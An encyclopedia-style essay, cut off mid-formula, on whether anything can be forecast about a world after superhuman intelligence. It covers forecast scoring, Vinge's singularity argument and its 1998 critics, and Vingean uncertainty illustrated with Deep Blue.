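# Prediction horizons: what can be known about a world after a radical transformation

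## What a prediction horizon is

The problem of prediction horizons is whether people who live before a radical transformation can know anything about the world after it, and how much trust their conclusions deserve. The general problem is as old as forecasting, since every forecast goes beyond what anyone has observed. It became a subject of its own in the 1980s and 1990s, when the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that people living before the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence could not know what the future would be like after it.

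A prediction horizon is the point past which a given forecaster, using given methods, can no longer tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Whether such a point exists, and where it lies, depends largely on what counts as telling the two apart.

### Forecasts and their scores

The forecasts that matter here state the probability of a future event. A single forecast of a 70% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong, whether or not it rains, but a long series of forecasts can be judged by its calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Resolution is how well the probabilities separate the events that happen from those that do not.

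The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the probabilities, measures both calibration and resolution. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the forecasts, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If half the events in a long run happen, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, because every forecast misses by 0.5. Suppose a second forecaster sorts the same events into two equal groups, says 90% for one and 10% for the other, and gets both rates right. In the 90% group, nine events in ten happen and add (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each, while the tenth does not happen and adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the average is 0.09. The 10% group has the same average. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so the second forecaster's improvement of 0.16 comes entirely from better resolution.

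A third forecaster uses the same labels of 90% and 10% but assigns them at random. Half the events in each group then happen, and the score rises to 0.41, much worse than a flat 50% forecast would have scored. Confident descriptions of the distant future run the same risk. Past a prediction horizon, a forecaster has no resolution, so the best available score comes from always stating the base rate (the overall frequency of the event). Any bolder forecast can be expected to score worse.

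Weather forecasters and ecologists use the same idea to quantify the horizon. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) defines a relative forecast limit as the moment when a forecast model is no better than a reference model, such as climatology, the long-term expectation for a variable that follows a cycle. Buizza and Leutbecher, working with forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-range Weather Forecasts, called this moment the "forecast skill horizon". Some predictions are still possible past that limit. For example, we know from climatology that five years from now, July in Paris will still be warmer than January. After a radical transformation, the reference model may fail along with the forecast model. Nobody has a climatology of worlds after such a change, so the base rate has to come from somewhere else, and people can reasonably disagree about where.

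Most claims about a transformed world are conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast is a forecast of what follows if a stated condition holds, without a claim that it will hold; the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives the form as "if x is done, y will result". Such forecasts can form a chain. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, writes the probability of a singularity as

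p(C) = p(C|B) · p(B|A) · p(A),

where C is the singularity, A is human-level artificial intelligence within 100 years, and B is a step between them. The equation holds if each event requires the one before it. Its use is that it keeps disagreements apart: one person may put p(A) at 0.1 and another at 0.9 while the two agree entirely on what would follow. The drawback lies in the scoring. If the condition never comes about, the forecast gets no score at all. If it comes about once, there is a single result to go on, and nobody can judge calibration from a single result.

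### What gives out at a horizon

The word "horizon" suggests a failure of sight, but sight is only one of the things that can fail.

Observation stops when no signal arrives, but prediction can continue. Even when the Moon blocked an Apollo spacecraft's radio signal, controllers in Houston could work out when the craft would come round the other side. They could do this because they had the laws of motion, a good measurement of where the craft had been, and words for everything that might be happening to it.

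Calculation fails when errors grow large enough to swamp the answer, or when it relies on laws that are untested in the conditions that matter. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) reviews a case in which researchers kept a community of aquatic species in a laboratory and could predict its population dynamics only 15 to 30 days ahead, because the dynamics were chaotic. The researchers could observe the community as often as they liked and could describe its possible future states by the number of each species, but they could not calculate which state would occur beyond that point.

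People cannot describe a future outcome when the concepts needed to describe it do not exist yet. A census official in 1850 could have extended employment trends from the census returns, but he could not have understood a question about what share of workers would write software in 2000. This condition is called unawareness, and it differs from giving a possibility a low probability. A forecaster who thinks an outcome unlikely has considered it and can raise its probability when evidence comes in. The official could not have considered software work at all, even if the probabilities he gave to the outcomes he knew of added up to one.

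These failures call for different remedies, so when someone claims that a future is unknowable, it is worth asking which failure the claim rests on. Loss of observation is the least serious, as the Apollo case suggests, and it applies to every future event, because no signal from the future reaches us. Anyone who argues that a transformation hides the world after it therefore has to show that calculation or description fails.

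### Whose horizon, and for which question

In 1997 Dan Clemmensen, a contributor to a futurist mailing list, defined the singularity as the point in the future past which prediction becomes meaningless, and took this to be Vinge's usage. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, replied that a singularity defined this way would be "observer-moment relative", meaning relative to one observer at one time. If Bostrom found a way to make a meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, the singularity would not occur for him, even if technical change ran away and computing power exploded as everyone expected. He thought "the horizon" was a more accurate name for what Clemmensen had defined, and hoped it would be less handy as an excuse for closing one's mind.

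A prediction horizon depends on what the predictor knows. Two people at the same date can therefore have different horizons, and one person's horizon can move in an afternoon if she learns something new. The claim that "the future after X is unpredictable" is incomplete unless we say who is predicting.

A prediction horizon also depends on the forecasting method. Petchey and colleagues define the forecast horizon as the distance, in time or some other dimension, at which a forecast's quality falls below a threshold of usefulness. They note that the horizon of weather forecasting has moved outward over past decades, although the atmosphere has become no more orderly. The improvement came partly from faster computers and partly from forecasters learning to run many slightly different simulations and to make better use of observations in them. Petchey and colleagues use a distinction from Beckage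 and colleagues between intrinsic predictability, which the best possible model of a system would achieve, and realised predictability, which a particular model does achieve. A failed forecast reveals only realised predictability, so the forecaster cannot tell from the failure alone whether nobody could predict the system or her model is poor. Much of the dispute over radical transformations concerns the gap between intrinsic and realised predictability. Even a chaotic system can sometimes be forecast usefully. The dynamics of influenza are nonlinear and intrinsically chaotic, but forecasters have predicted the timing of an outbreak's peak up to seven weeks in advance.

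A prediction horizon also depends on what is being predicted. *Predictability or pondering prediction* (Wesselkamp, 2025) describes neural network forecasts of soil temperature and moisture at one site in southern France, Condom-en-Armagnac, from February to April, checked against measurements from the ground. Temperature was hard to predict at the surface, where the soil follows the weather, and became more predictable with depth. At the same place, in the same season and with the same model, a difference in depth of a few hand's breadths changed how far ahead a forecast was useful.

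A horizon marks where a forecast stops being good enough for some purpose, so even the threshold is a choice. In one of their simulations of a chaotic population, Petchey and colleagues measured the correlation between the predicted and the true population and set the threshold at 0.5, which they call arbitrary. The correlation fell from near 1 to almost nothing within 30 generations at most, so a higher or lower threshold would have moved the horizon by some generations even though the population and the model stayed the same. The purpose of a forecast is much less clear when deciding how to prepare for a transformed civilisation than when deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

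Predictability is therefore a matter of degree, as Bostrom holds in *The Future of Humanity*. On his account, the future can be somewhat predictable even if nobody can identify the one future that will occur. It is enough that the evidence rules out at least one scenario, or that we have a basis for giving different probabilities to different possibilities or for criticising someone else's probabilities as less reasonable.

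Nielsen had proposed a similar test in 1998. The economist Robin Hanson had invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and thirteen did, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Nielsen, one of the thirteen, asked what "unpredictable" could mean. He suggested that a future is predictable to the extent that we can assign unequal probabilities to its possibilities. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability that he would, so it would be odd to call the election unpredictable.

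The test needs some repair because its result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who gives even odds to "humanity survives" and "humanity does not" has given uneven odds once the first outcome is split into "survives on Earth alone" and "survives on several planets", though they know no more than before. Anyone can also write down unequal numbers, as the forecaster with the random labels did, with a penalty of 0.41. Bostrom's wording is safer because it asks for a basis for the numbers. To score well, a forecaster needs resolution, and unequal probabilities without it make the score worse.

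Even with that repair, the standard is low, and perhaps every future meets it, since physics alone excludes some outcomes. So the literal claim that nothing can be known about a transformed world is almost certainly false, and also not very interesting. It is harder to say how much can be known, about which features of that world, and whether it is enough to act on.

How far away a date is does not settle what can be predicted about it. Hanson (1998), in a mailing-list message titled *Re: The Singularity*, granted that predicting at time A what will happen at time B gets harder as the gap widens, whatever the two dates are. Claiming a singularity is much stronger, because it means that one particular date is special. Bostrom doubts even that prediction always gets harder with distance. It may be very hard to say where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but easy to say that she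 will be at her destination after five hours. He suggests that the very distant future may be relatively easy to predict, because cosmology covers it, and that the period between now and then may be harder.

### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where an equation goes to infinity and stops giving meaningful results (SF Encyclopedia, *Singularity*). The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote *John von Neumann* (1958) in memory of his late friend and colleague. In it he recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

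Both men knew the technical meaning. Arbitrarily close to an essential singularity, a function takes almost every possible value, which makes it about as unpredictable as a function can be. It is unclear whether the term was meant that exactly in conversation. Ulam also says that von Neumann's knowledge of history led him to forecast events by "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first defined, but it cannot pass through a singularity. According to Ulam, most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were amazingly correct. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately, but it did not.

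By his own later account, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction entry *Singularity*, Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* that compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He lists it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his first piece on the subject in print. Ten years later, his full essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), described a point where "our models must be discarded". Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he read as being about ordinary progress going very fast, whereas he saw the creation of minds greater than human as the essence of the singularity.

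An article from the Long Now Foundation distinguishes two parts of a black hole that writers on the subject tend to confuse. The event horizon is the boundary past which nothing, including light, can be seen. The singularity is the point at the centre, where, as the physicist Stephen Hawking put it, the laws of science themselves would break down. We can still calculate what happens beyond an event horizon, even though we can't observe it, but we can't calculate what happens at a singularity. Vinge's 1983 image was of the singularity, which fits the phrase about discarding models. Later writers have mostly used the event horizon instead, which is a weaker comparison.

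By the time the futurist Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, surveyed the literature, the word had picked up nine meanings:

- accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster and the economy and society change with it;
- self-improving technology, in which better tools speed up the making of better tools;
- an intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop;
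- the emergence of superintelligence, an agent that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks;
- a prediction horizon, in which rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge and experience;
- a phase transition to new forms of organisation, for instance from humanity to some successor;
- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes;
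- an inflexion point, where growth along an S-shaped curve stops speeding up and begins to slow;
- infinite progress in a finite time, which few if any people think plausible.

Sandberg adds that many writers, including Vinge in his own essay, combine several of these. The prediction horizon differs from the other items on the list because it is a limit on a forecaster rather than an event or process in the world. Any of the others could happen without a prediction horizon. An intelligence explosion that somebody foresaw in fair detail would still be an intelligence explosion. Bostrom made this complaint to Clemmensen in 1997, and it is a good reason to argue about the two separately.

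Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, sorted these views into three schools in a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and gave each school a core claim and a strong one. The core claim of the Accelerating Change school is that technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past suggests. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, so one can use them to date future inventions fairly precisely. The core claim of the Event Horizon school, where Yudkowsky puts Vinge, is that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind from the present. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because one would have to be as smart as those minds to know what they would do. The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school is that using intelligence to improve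 intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement then triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, like a chain reaction, until superintelligence results.

Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Suppose someone describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. He is trying to predict what minds will do that the Event Horizon school considers unpredictable. He is also assuming that progress continues at its old pace, when the Intelligence Explosion school expects it to run at the speed of transistors. Nor can anyone consistently believe both that a curve gives the date of each breakthrough in this century and that nothing can be known about the world after one of those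 breakthroughs.

The core and strong claims differ most in the Event Horizon school, since a future can be very strange and still partly predictable. Vinge did not always insist on the strong claim. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, his reply to the critics Hanson had gathered, Vinge (1998) claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

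## Vinge's claim that the world after superhuman intelligence is unknowable

In his 1993 essay, which also circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers that wake up, from networks of computers and their users, from close links between people and machines, or from biological improvements to the human mind. Much of the essay is about whether anyone can prevent or guide the event. Vinge never argues step by step that the world afterwards is unknowable, but his remarks in the essay and elsewhere amount to this argument:

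1. Superhuman minds will come to shape the world.
2. They will stand to us as we stand to goldfish.
3. A mind so far below another can know nothing of the other's world.
4. Therefore, we can know nothing of the world after superhuman minds arrive.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge compares the coming change with the gap between humans and "the lower animals". He writes that an ultraintelligent machine would not be our tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The essay does not mention goldfish. Hanson quoted the goldfish comparison in his 1998 comment on Vinge, and both he and Nielsen quoted the phrase "completely unknowable". Vinge defended the comparison and the phrase as his own.

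Vinge expected such a wide gap because of what he called strong superhumanity. A human mind running a million times faster would be only weakly superhuman. He illustrated the limits of speed by asking whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run through a dog's mind at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts over links far faster than speech, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. He thought our ideas of good and evil would not fit the new era because they assume separate, lasting minds that communicate slowly. He was therefore predicting mainly that our concepts would fail to describe the new era, although the speed of events would also make it harder to calculate what would happen.

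The essay comes closest to the conclusion in a passage on "hard" science-fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology may do. Vinge reported that they felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, he wrote, but now their most careful extrapolations soon reached the unknowable. This is weak evidence, because it shows that a group of writers could not predict further ahead with their own methods, which is a fact about realised predictability.

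The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise. The critics whose comments Hanson collected in 1998 attacked all three between them.

### How much of the world superhuman minds would shape

Nielsen found three separate hypotheses inside Vinge's claim:

- Dominant AI: within a few decades, machines will dominate every area of life in which human superiority has mattered.
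- Incomprehensibility: if they do, we can make no predictions past that point.
- Defeatism: new technology will make possible anything the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in trying to predict.

He regarded Dominant AI as highly questionable and the other two as far too pessimistic. He pointed out that very intelligent people do not always seek power. The physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. Humans and bacteria can both be called dominant on Earth, depending on the definition. If superintelligent machines wanted things that people do not compete for, much of human life would continue and be about as predictable as it is now. Against defeatism, he argued that nobody yet knows exactly what the laws of physics allow, so finding the limits is useful even if technology later reaches all of them.

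Vinge thought it plausible that humans and superhumans could share the same territory. Superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, though he feared that some "second and third rate superhumans" would stay behind with humans. He was more doubtful that superhuman minds would depend on ordinary ones. The philosopher Max More had argued that a superintelligence would need money, other people's cooperation and the results of slow experiments, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of the organisations around it. Businesses, for example, had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Vinge, replying to a related point from the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, thought it plausible that the new minds would soon have their own infrastructure.

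Neither side had evidence to settle this, but the answer affects how much the argument can prove. If superhuman minds control only part of the world, the argument implies only that this part is unknowable.

The premise also conflicts with the conclusion, because it is itself a forecast about the world after superhuman minds arrive. If we can know nothing about that world, we cannot know that those minds will shape it, and the argument loses one of its premises. Vinge could reply that this is the only thing we can know about that world, but he would then have to explain why we can know this fact and not others.

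### Goldfish and general minds

Hanson denied that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with each unable to understand those far above it. On his account, a goldfish fails to understand us mainly because it seems incapable of any abstract thought, rather than because we are so far above it. Our best theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and compute a huge range of results, and much more restricted ones. Humans probably became general systems when they acquired language. Hanson granted that understanding the most competitive new minds might take concepts that nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that people could not develop those concepts or at least have them explained. For example, researchers had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious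 thought. Groups also understand things that no single member does, so humanity can understand more than any one person.

Hanson saw no sharp horizon, writing that our vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities". Unlike a wall, which hides everything behind it equally, fog leaves large shapes visible after small ones have vanished. If he is right, a forecaster loses sight of the details of a transformed world before its broad features.

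On his site The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly also rejects the idea that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. He compares intelligences to symphonies, which differ in pitch, melody and tempo as well as loudness. If he is right, "as far above us as we are above goldfish" has no definite meaning, and a mind could be opaque to us in one respect but easy to understand in another.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. His example of the dog does not help him much, since Hanson can say that a dog, like a goldfish, lacks the general ability that people have. They disagree about whether human generality is the last threshold of its kind or another lies above it. Hanson's weakest evidence on this point is his remark that even some very stupid computer programs can understand almost anything if we explain it in enough detail. In 1998 that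 was true only in the sense that a computer can follow any set of instructions, which does not require understanding what they are for.

Damien Sullivan, another of the commentators, gave a fuller reason to think that no further threshold exists. A universal computer, as defined by the mathematician Alan Turing, can carry out any procedure that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Sullivan argued that many people seem able to act as universal computers. He pictured all truths as a square and human knowledge as a branching tree inside it. A newborn superintelligence might find every branch obvious and quickly grow several more layers, but it would still be inside the square. He compared the difference between its mind and ours to that between a Pentium processor and the older, slower 8086, or between a large memory and a small one. He thought that believing in a difference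 in kind above us, like that between a computer and a wristwatch, was purely a matter of faith, though he added that he might never know if he was wrong.

Sullivan conceded that some ideas might need more memory than we have and that beings thinking a thousand times faster could swamp us all. In a passage on confining a superhuman machine, Vinge imagines a much larger gap, with masters who think a million times more slowly than their captive. If they traced its thoughts step by step, they would spend more than eleven days on each second of thought and about 2,700 years on each day. Prediction seldom needs such a reconstruction. We can predict that a friend will turn up for lunch without simulating her brain, but Turing's theorem isn't what makes this possible.

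Sullivan claimed only that a broad-minded person could understand anything a superintelligence did, "given time and data". A forecaster working before the transformation lacks the data and may lack the time. Universal computation is a good reason to doubt that any thought is permanently beyond human understanding, but it does not establish what we can foresee.

A later online debate was about the same distinction. In *Why do people think humans are stupid*, DragonGod asked whether humans and a superhuman AI differ in kind. One commenter took the question to be whether an AI could think a thought that no human could understand even in a billion years. The commenter had no idea, but thought the answer made no practical difference, because an AI powerful enough to destroy us could do so whether the gap was one of kind or of amount.

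### What insects know about people

Even if Hanson and Sullivan are wrong, and superhuman minds are as far above us as we are above much simpler animals, we may still be able to know something about their world. The programmer Hal Finney made this point in a message to the mailing list where the discussion continued (Finney 1998). He began with the popular analogy that posthumans will be to us as we are to insects. Insects probably understand nothing in our sense of the word, so instead of asking whether they understand people, he asked whether an insect's model of the world predicts human behaviour at the level of detail that the model covers.

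By that standard, insects do fairly well. A butterfly's instincts contain a working model of flowers, hunger and predators, and make it avoid large animals. Some people try to catch butterflies, so treating people as a possible threat is a correct prediction, even though the butterfly doesn't understand collecting. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long thrived alongside people without predicting anything else about us. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict some simple features of posthuman behaviour without coming close to understanding posthuman thought.

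This refutes the premise that a far lower mind can know nothing of a higher one's world, without assuming that humans have passed any special threshold. But it gives less reason to think we could know much. Natural selection fitted the butterfly's instincts to large animals over a very long series of encounters, whereas people have had no encounters with superhuman minds. An insect's instincts also fail when the stakes for it are highest. A flea's instincts suit it well to life on a dog but don't prepare it for flea powder, and our understanding may fail in the same way when we ask whether humanity will survive a transformation.

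Nielsen was confident that physics and computer science could rule out some futures, but was not sure that anyone could say much about social, political and economic institutions. Forecasters find those hard to predict even in their own society.

### Forecasts that rest on default assumptions

In the 1998 exchange, Yudkowsky gave a better argument for unknowability than the one about the goldfish. He observed that people who ask how the singularity will alter our world imagine one change and fill in the rest with default assumptions. These defaults come from what people have seen as normal, which can be traced to evolution, to physics at the scale of everyday objects, or to game theory (the study of how agents choose when their results depend on one another) as it applies to mortals. He claimed that none of these would survive the singularity.

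- **Evolution:** A superintelligence could override whatever natural selection had imposed.
- **Everyday physics:** A flying basketball contains an enormous number of particles that could be computing something, and between them they carry out one simple calculation, the path of the ball. A superintelligence could simulate the ball and put the rest of that matter to better use.
- **Game theory:** There may no longer be conflicting goals, limited resources or even more than one agent.

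Yudkowsky proposed that anyone who wants to argue about life after the singularity must be able to program the argument into a blank-slate AI, one that shares none of our background. Someone who forecasts that cities will grow after the transformation, for example, is assuming that bodies will need shelter, work will draw people together, and land will be scarce, and would have to state each assumption and give a reason to think it still holds. Yudkowsky's own answer to the question of what life would be like afterwards was "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

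This argument does not depend on ranking minds, so Hanson's and Sullivan's objections do not apply to it. A person who could fully understand a superhuman mind once somebody explained it to her may still make bad forecasts today, because an assumption she never noticed has stopped being true. Vinge's remarks about merging minds are also an argument of this type. Most of what we say about people assumes that one person stays separate from another, and we could easily carry that assumption into a world where it is false.

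Still, the test rules out only forecasts whose assumptions no longer hold, and Yudkowsky did not show that every assumption fails. The Australian writer Damien Broderick, who also accepted that our history might offer no guidance, made an exception for "the austere rules of game-theory, and the remote laws of physics". Yudkowsky's case against game theory consists of questions, and a forecaster can turn each one into a condition. If several agents exist, want incompatible things and have limited resources, then game theory applies to them whatever they are made from. Bostrom similarly argued that if independent agents compete after the singularity, economic rationality will make some of their behaviour predictable.

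Yudkowsky didn't follow his own advice either. In the same comment he wrote of a sunrise after which the Earth and the Sun would become computing elements, and he was sure enough that the singularity would be good to say that his first loyalty was to it rather than to humanity. These are forecasts about the world after the singularity. The claim about the basketball depends on the fundamental laws of physics still holding, since those laws determine how much computing a given amount of matter can do. His argument is best taken as a warning to forecasters of all kinds about hidden premises.

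### Unpredictability and planning

Bostrom separated three ideas that Vinge seemed to combine: Verticality, an extremely steep rise in the pace of technological progress; the arrival of Superintelligence; and Unpredictability. He understood Unpredictability as the very strong claim that we cannot obtain any knowledge of the world after the singularity. He argued that Verticality and Superintelligence could both be true without Unpredictability being true, so he objected, as he had to Clemmensen, to making Unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity.

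Bostrom also argued that people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so should be able to influence what those minds value. With very advanced technology, those minds could then make the world fit their values. A prediction can therefore start from a fairly small number of values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. For each value, the world would approach the state that contains as much as possible of whatever that value favours. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis because events, once on one of these tracks, would follow it to the end.

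The track hypothesis depends on the creators giving a superintelligence the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged that this could go wrong, but only through "a serious mistake", and he did not estimate how likely one was. He conceded that even if the hypothesis is true and we know which value wins, we might know little about the result. It might be very hard to work out what arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, and we might have no idea what it would feel like to live in that world. In that sense, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. But someone who can't imagine what a life feels like can still predict much of what the people living it will do.

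Bostrom's other objection concerned the effect of believing the claim. If we were convinced of Unpredictability, we would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since we could not anticipate what our actions now would do to the world after it. Suppose that *a* and *b* are two ways of bringing about superintelligence and *V* is the value of the world that results. To prefer *a* for the sake of that world, a person has to believe that

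E(*V* | *a*) > E(*V* | *b*),

where E is the expected value. If she can know nothing of that world, she has no grounds for this inequality or for its reverse, and the same holds for every other pair of options. A cautious person might still want to delay the whole thing and keep the world she knows. She could not have a reason to bring it about in one way instead of another.

The objection shows that nobody can consistently believe Unpredictability while trying to steer the outcome, as Vinge was, though Unpredictability could still be true. In 1993 he wrote that we are "the initiators", free to set the starting conditions so that events turn out less badly than they might, though he warned that the right nudge might not be obvious. He suggested research on joining human and machine intelligence, partly because he hoped it would be safer than building an independent AI, but he admitted that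 he was not sure it would be. Such doubts make sense only if some outcomes are more likely under one policy than under another.

Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many capable people from thinking past a certain point, and that some of Vinge's admirers rebuked anyone who tried. He quoted Sandberg's remark that the word ends inquiry the way "It is the Will of God" does, and asked Vinge to rebuke the admirers instead. Vinge answered that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the transition was slow, this speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

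### What the narrower claim still asserts

The commentators criticised Vinge's claim of unknowability more often than anything else he had written. This surprised him, because most people he talked to doubted that human-level machines were possible. He replied by reducing his position to what he called its mild form, which he thought very credible. It held that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable".

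Vinge's intuition still favoured the strong form, but he increasingly found a picture like Hanson's plausible. Perhaps the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no deeper than a human mind and would rely on extraordinarily good intuition, much as we rely on unconscious mental processes. Such a being would be fairly easy to imagine, even though the whole system would be far more competent than a person.

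The narrower claim largely ended the argument about knowability. Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and objected to little in the new wording. He thought the remaining dispute was about timing. Almost everyone would agree that our descendants a billion years from now may be very hard to imagine, but Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Nine days later, after Vinge had restated his two points, Hanson gave up on the focused debate he had wanted. Vinge seemed to him to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

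That is a little unfair, because the word "qualitatively" still has some meaning. Vinge explained it in the mailing-list discussion that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) held that September. Michael Lorrey had proposed that the singularity is a horizon that always recedes, because people who approach it become more intelligent and see further. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would regard it as a horizon. He preferred "singularity" because "horizon" suggested the technological horizons of the past, which the flexible human mind could adapt to. He expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He also doubted that the people who crossed over would still be themselves in any useful sense, and compared them to an embryo that becomes a child.

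Under the narrower claim, people who have not been enhanced could know many things about the later world, but its progress would be harder for them to understand than any past progress was, and patient teaching would not fully remove the difficulty. Vinge and Hanson still differ on teaching, since Hanson thought that people could learn any new concepts they needed.

The most direct way to test Vinge's claim would be to see whether specialists can learn what a superior mind has discovered. Hanson's view gains support if they can follow an explanation and then use the idea to predict something new. Vinge's view gains support if, after years of good teaching, they can confirm that a discovery works but still can't explain why.

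Existing organisations offer a partial comparison. Sullivan pointed out in the same discussion that reportedly no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, and that a chief executive bases decisions on more prior thinking than any individual could do. He concluded that in this respect the singularity had already happened. If so, people can still predict much of what matters to them, such as whether the aeroplane will arrive, even though they no longer understand the whole. But a company consists of people who can each explain their own part, while a strongly superhuman mind might have no parts that a person could follow.

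Vinge thought that if engineers began to build very large systems by non-deterministic, biological methods, the most powerful systems of ten or fifteen years later might be easiest to describe in animal terms. He meant this as a sign that the singularity was coming. Engineers now make the most capable AI systems by training neural networks on data, which fits his description fairly well. They do not write the rules such a network follows, so they cannot tell from its design why it behaves as it does. This supports the narrower claim for the machines themselves, but leaves open whether people will also fail to understand what the machines discover.

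Forecasting records could also help test Vinge's claim. If he is right, forecasts about the direction of research should lose resolution faster in fields where machines do the leading work than in comparable fields where people do, and should not recover as forecasters gain experience. But a forecaster who cannot follow the work may still be able to predict what it will achieve. Only someone who plays at least as well as a strong chess player could predict that player's every move, but a much weaker player can predict who will win.

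## Predicting what a smarter agent achieves without predicting its moves

If a club player could name the move that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would make in any chess position, she could make those moves herself and play as well as Deep Blue. She does not play that well, so she cannot name its moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety, gives the general rule that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones when perfect play is out of reach.

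The rule concerns predicting every move exactly, so a weaker player can still predict some of them. The club player can be fairly sure that Deep Blue will recapture a queen. She might even predict most of its moves and still lose, because the few she missed decided the game. One reader of the article objected that a person could find Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its program by hand. That is true, but the person would then be playing as well as Deep Blue, only far too slowly to finish a game. The rule holds for people with limited time to think and no machine to help them.

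Unpredictable moves do not show that an agent is clever. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we cannot foresee its strategies. A program can be uncontainable yet less competent than a person overall, if it searches among options that people find hard to handle.

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact moves, because it played chess better than they did. They still knew that it would try to win, and the better they made it, the more confident they could be that it would succeed. Being unsure what a more capable agent will do, while being fairly sure what it will achieve, is called Vingean uncertainty. An AI that designed its own successor would be in the same position as the programmers, since it would have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor would observe or do.

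### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game. Suppose the club player knows so little about Deep Blue's openings that she gives each move a 5% chance. Her forecast is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the 20 will occur, but it has no resolution. RandomBlue is a hypothetical player that draws each move at random from the probabilities she would give to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. In any position, she has the same beliefs about what either player will do next, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

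Suppose, for example, that a position has only two moves, one winning and one losing, and she cannot tell which is which. Deep Blue can, so it will play the winning move. She therefore gives each move a 50% chance of being played, but gives Deep Blue a 100% chance of winning. RandomBlue in effect tosses a coin, so she again gives each move 50%, but she gives RandomBlue only a 50% chance of winning. The chances of winning differ because Deep Blue's choice depends on which move wins, while RandomBlue's does not.

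That fact follows from the rules of chess, which she knows. With enough computing power she could work it out, and she would then give Deep Blue a 100% chance of playing one particular move. RandomBlue, still using her old probabilities, would play that move only half the time, so her predictions for the two players would differ. She can assign the same probabilities to both players' moves and still expect different results only because she cannot compute all the consequences of what she already believes.

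The gap widens over a full game. If 5 of the 20 moves in a typical position are blunders that she could punish, RandomBlue has about a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of avoiding them for 20 turns in a row. Deep Blue will avoid nearly all of them. If Deep Blue makes a move that she thought was poor, she should suspect that it is better than anything she had seen, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably just bad, and she can expect to win sooner.

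Chess players measure differences in strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

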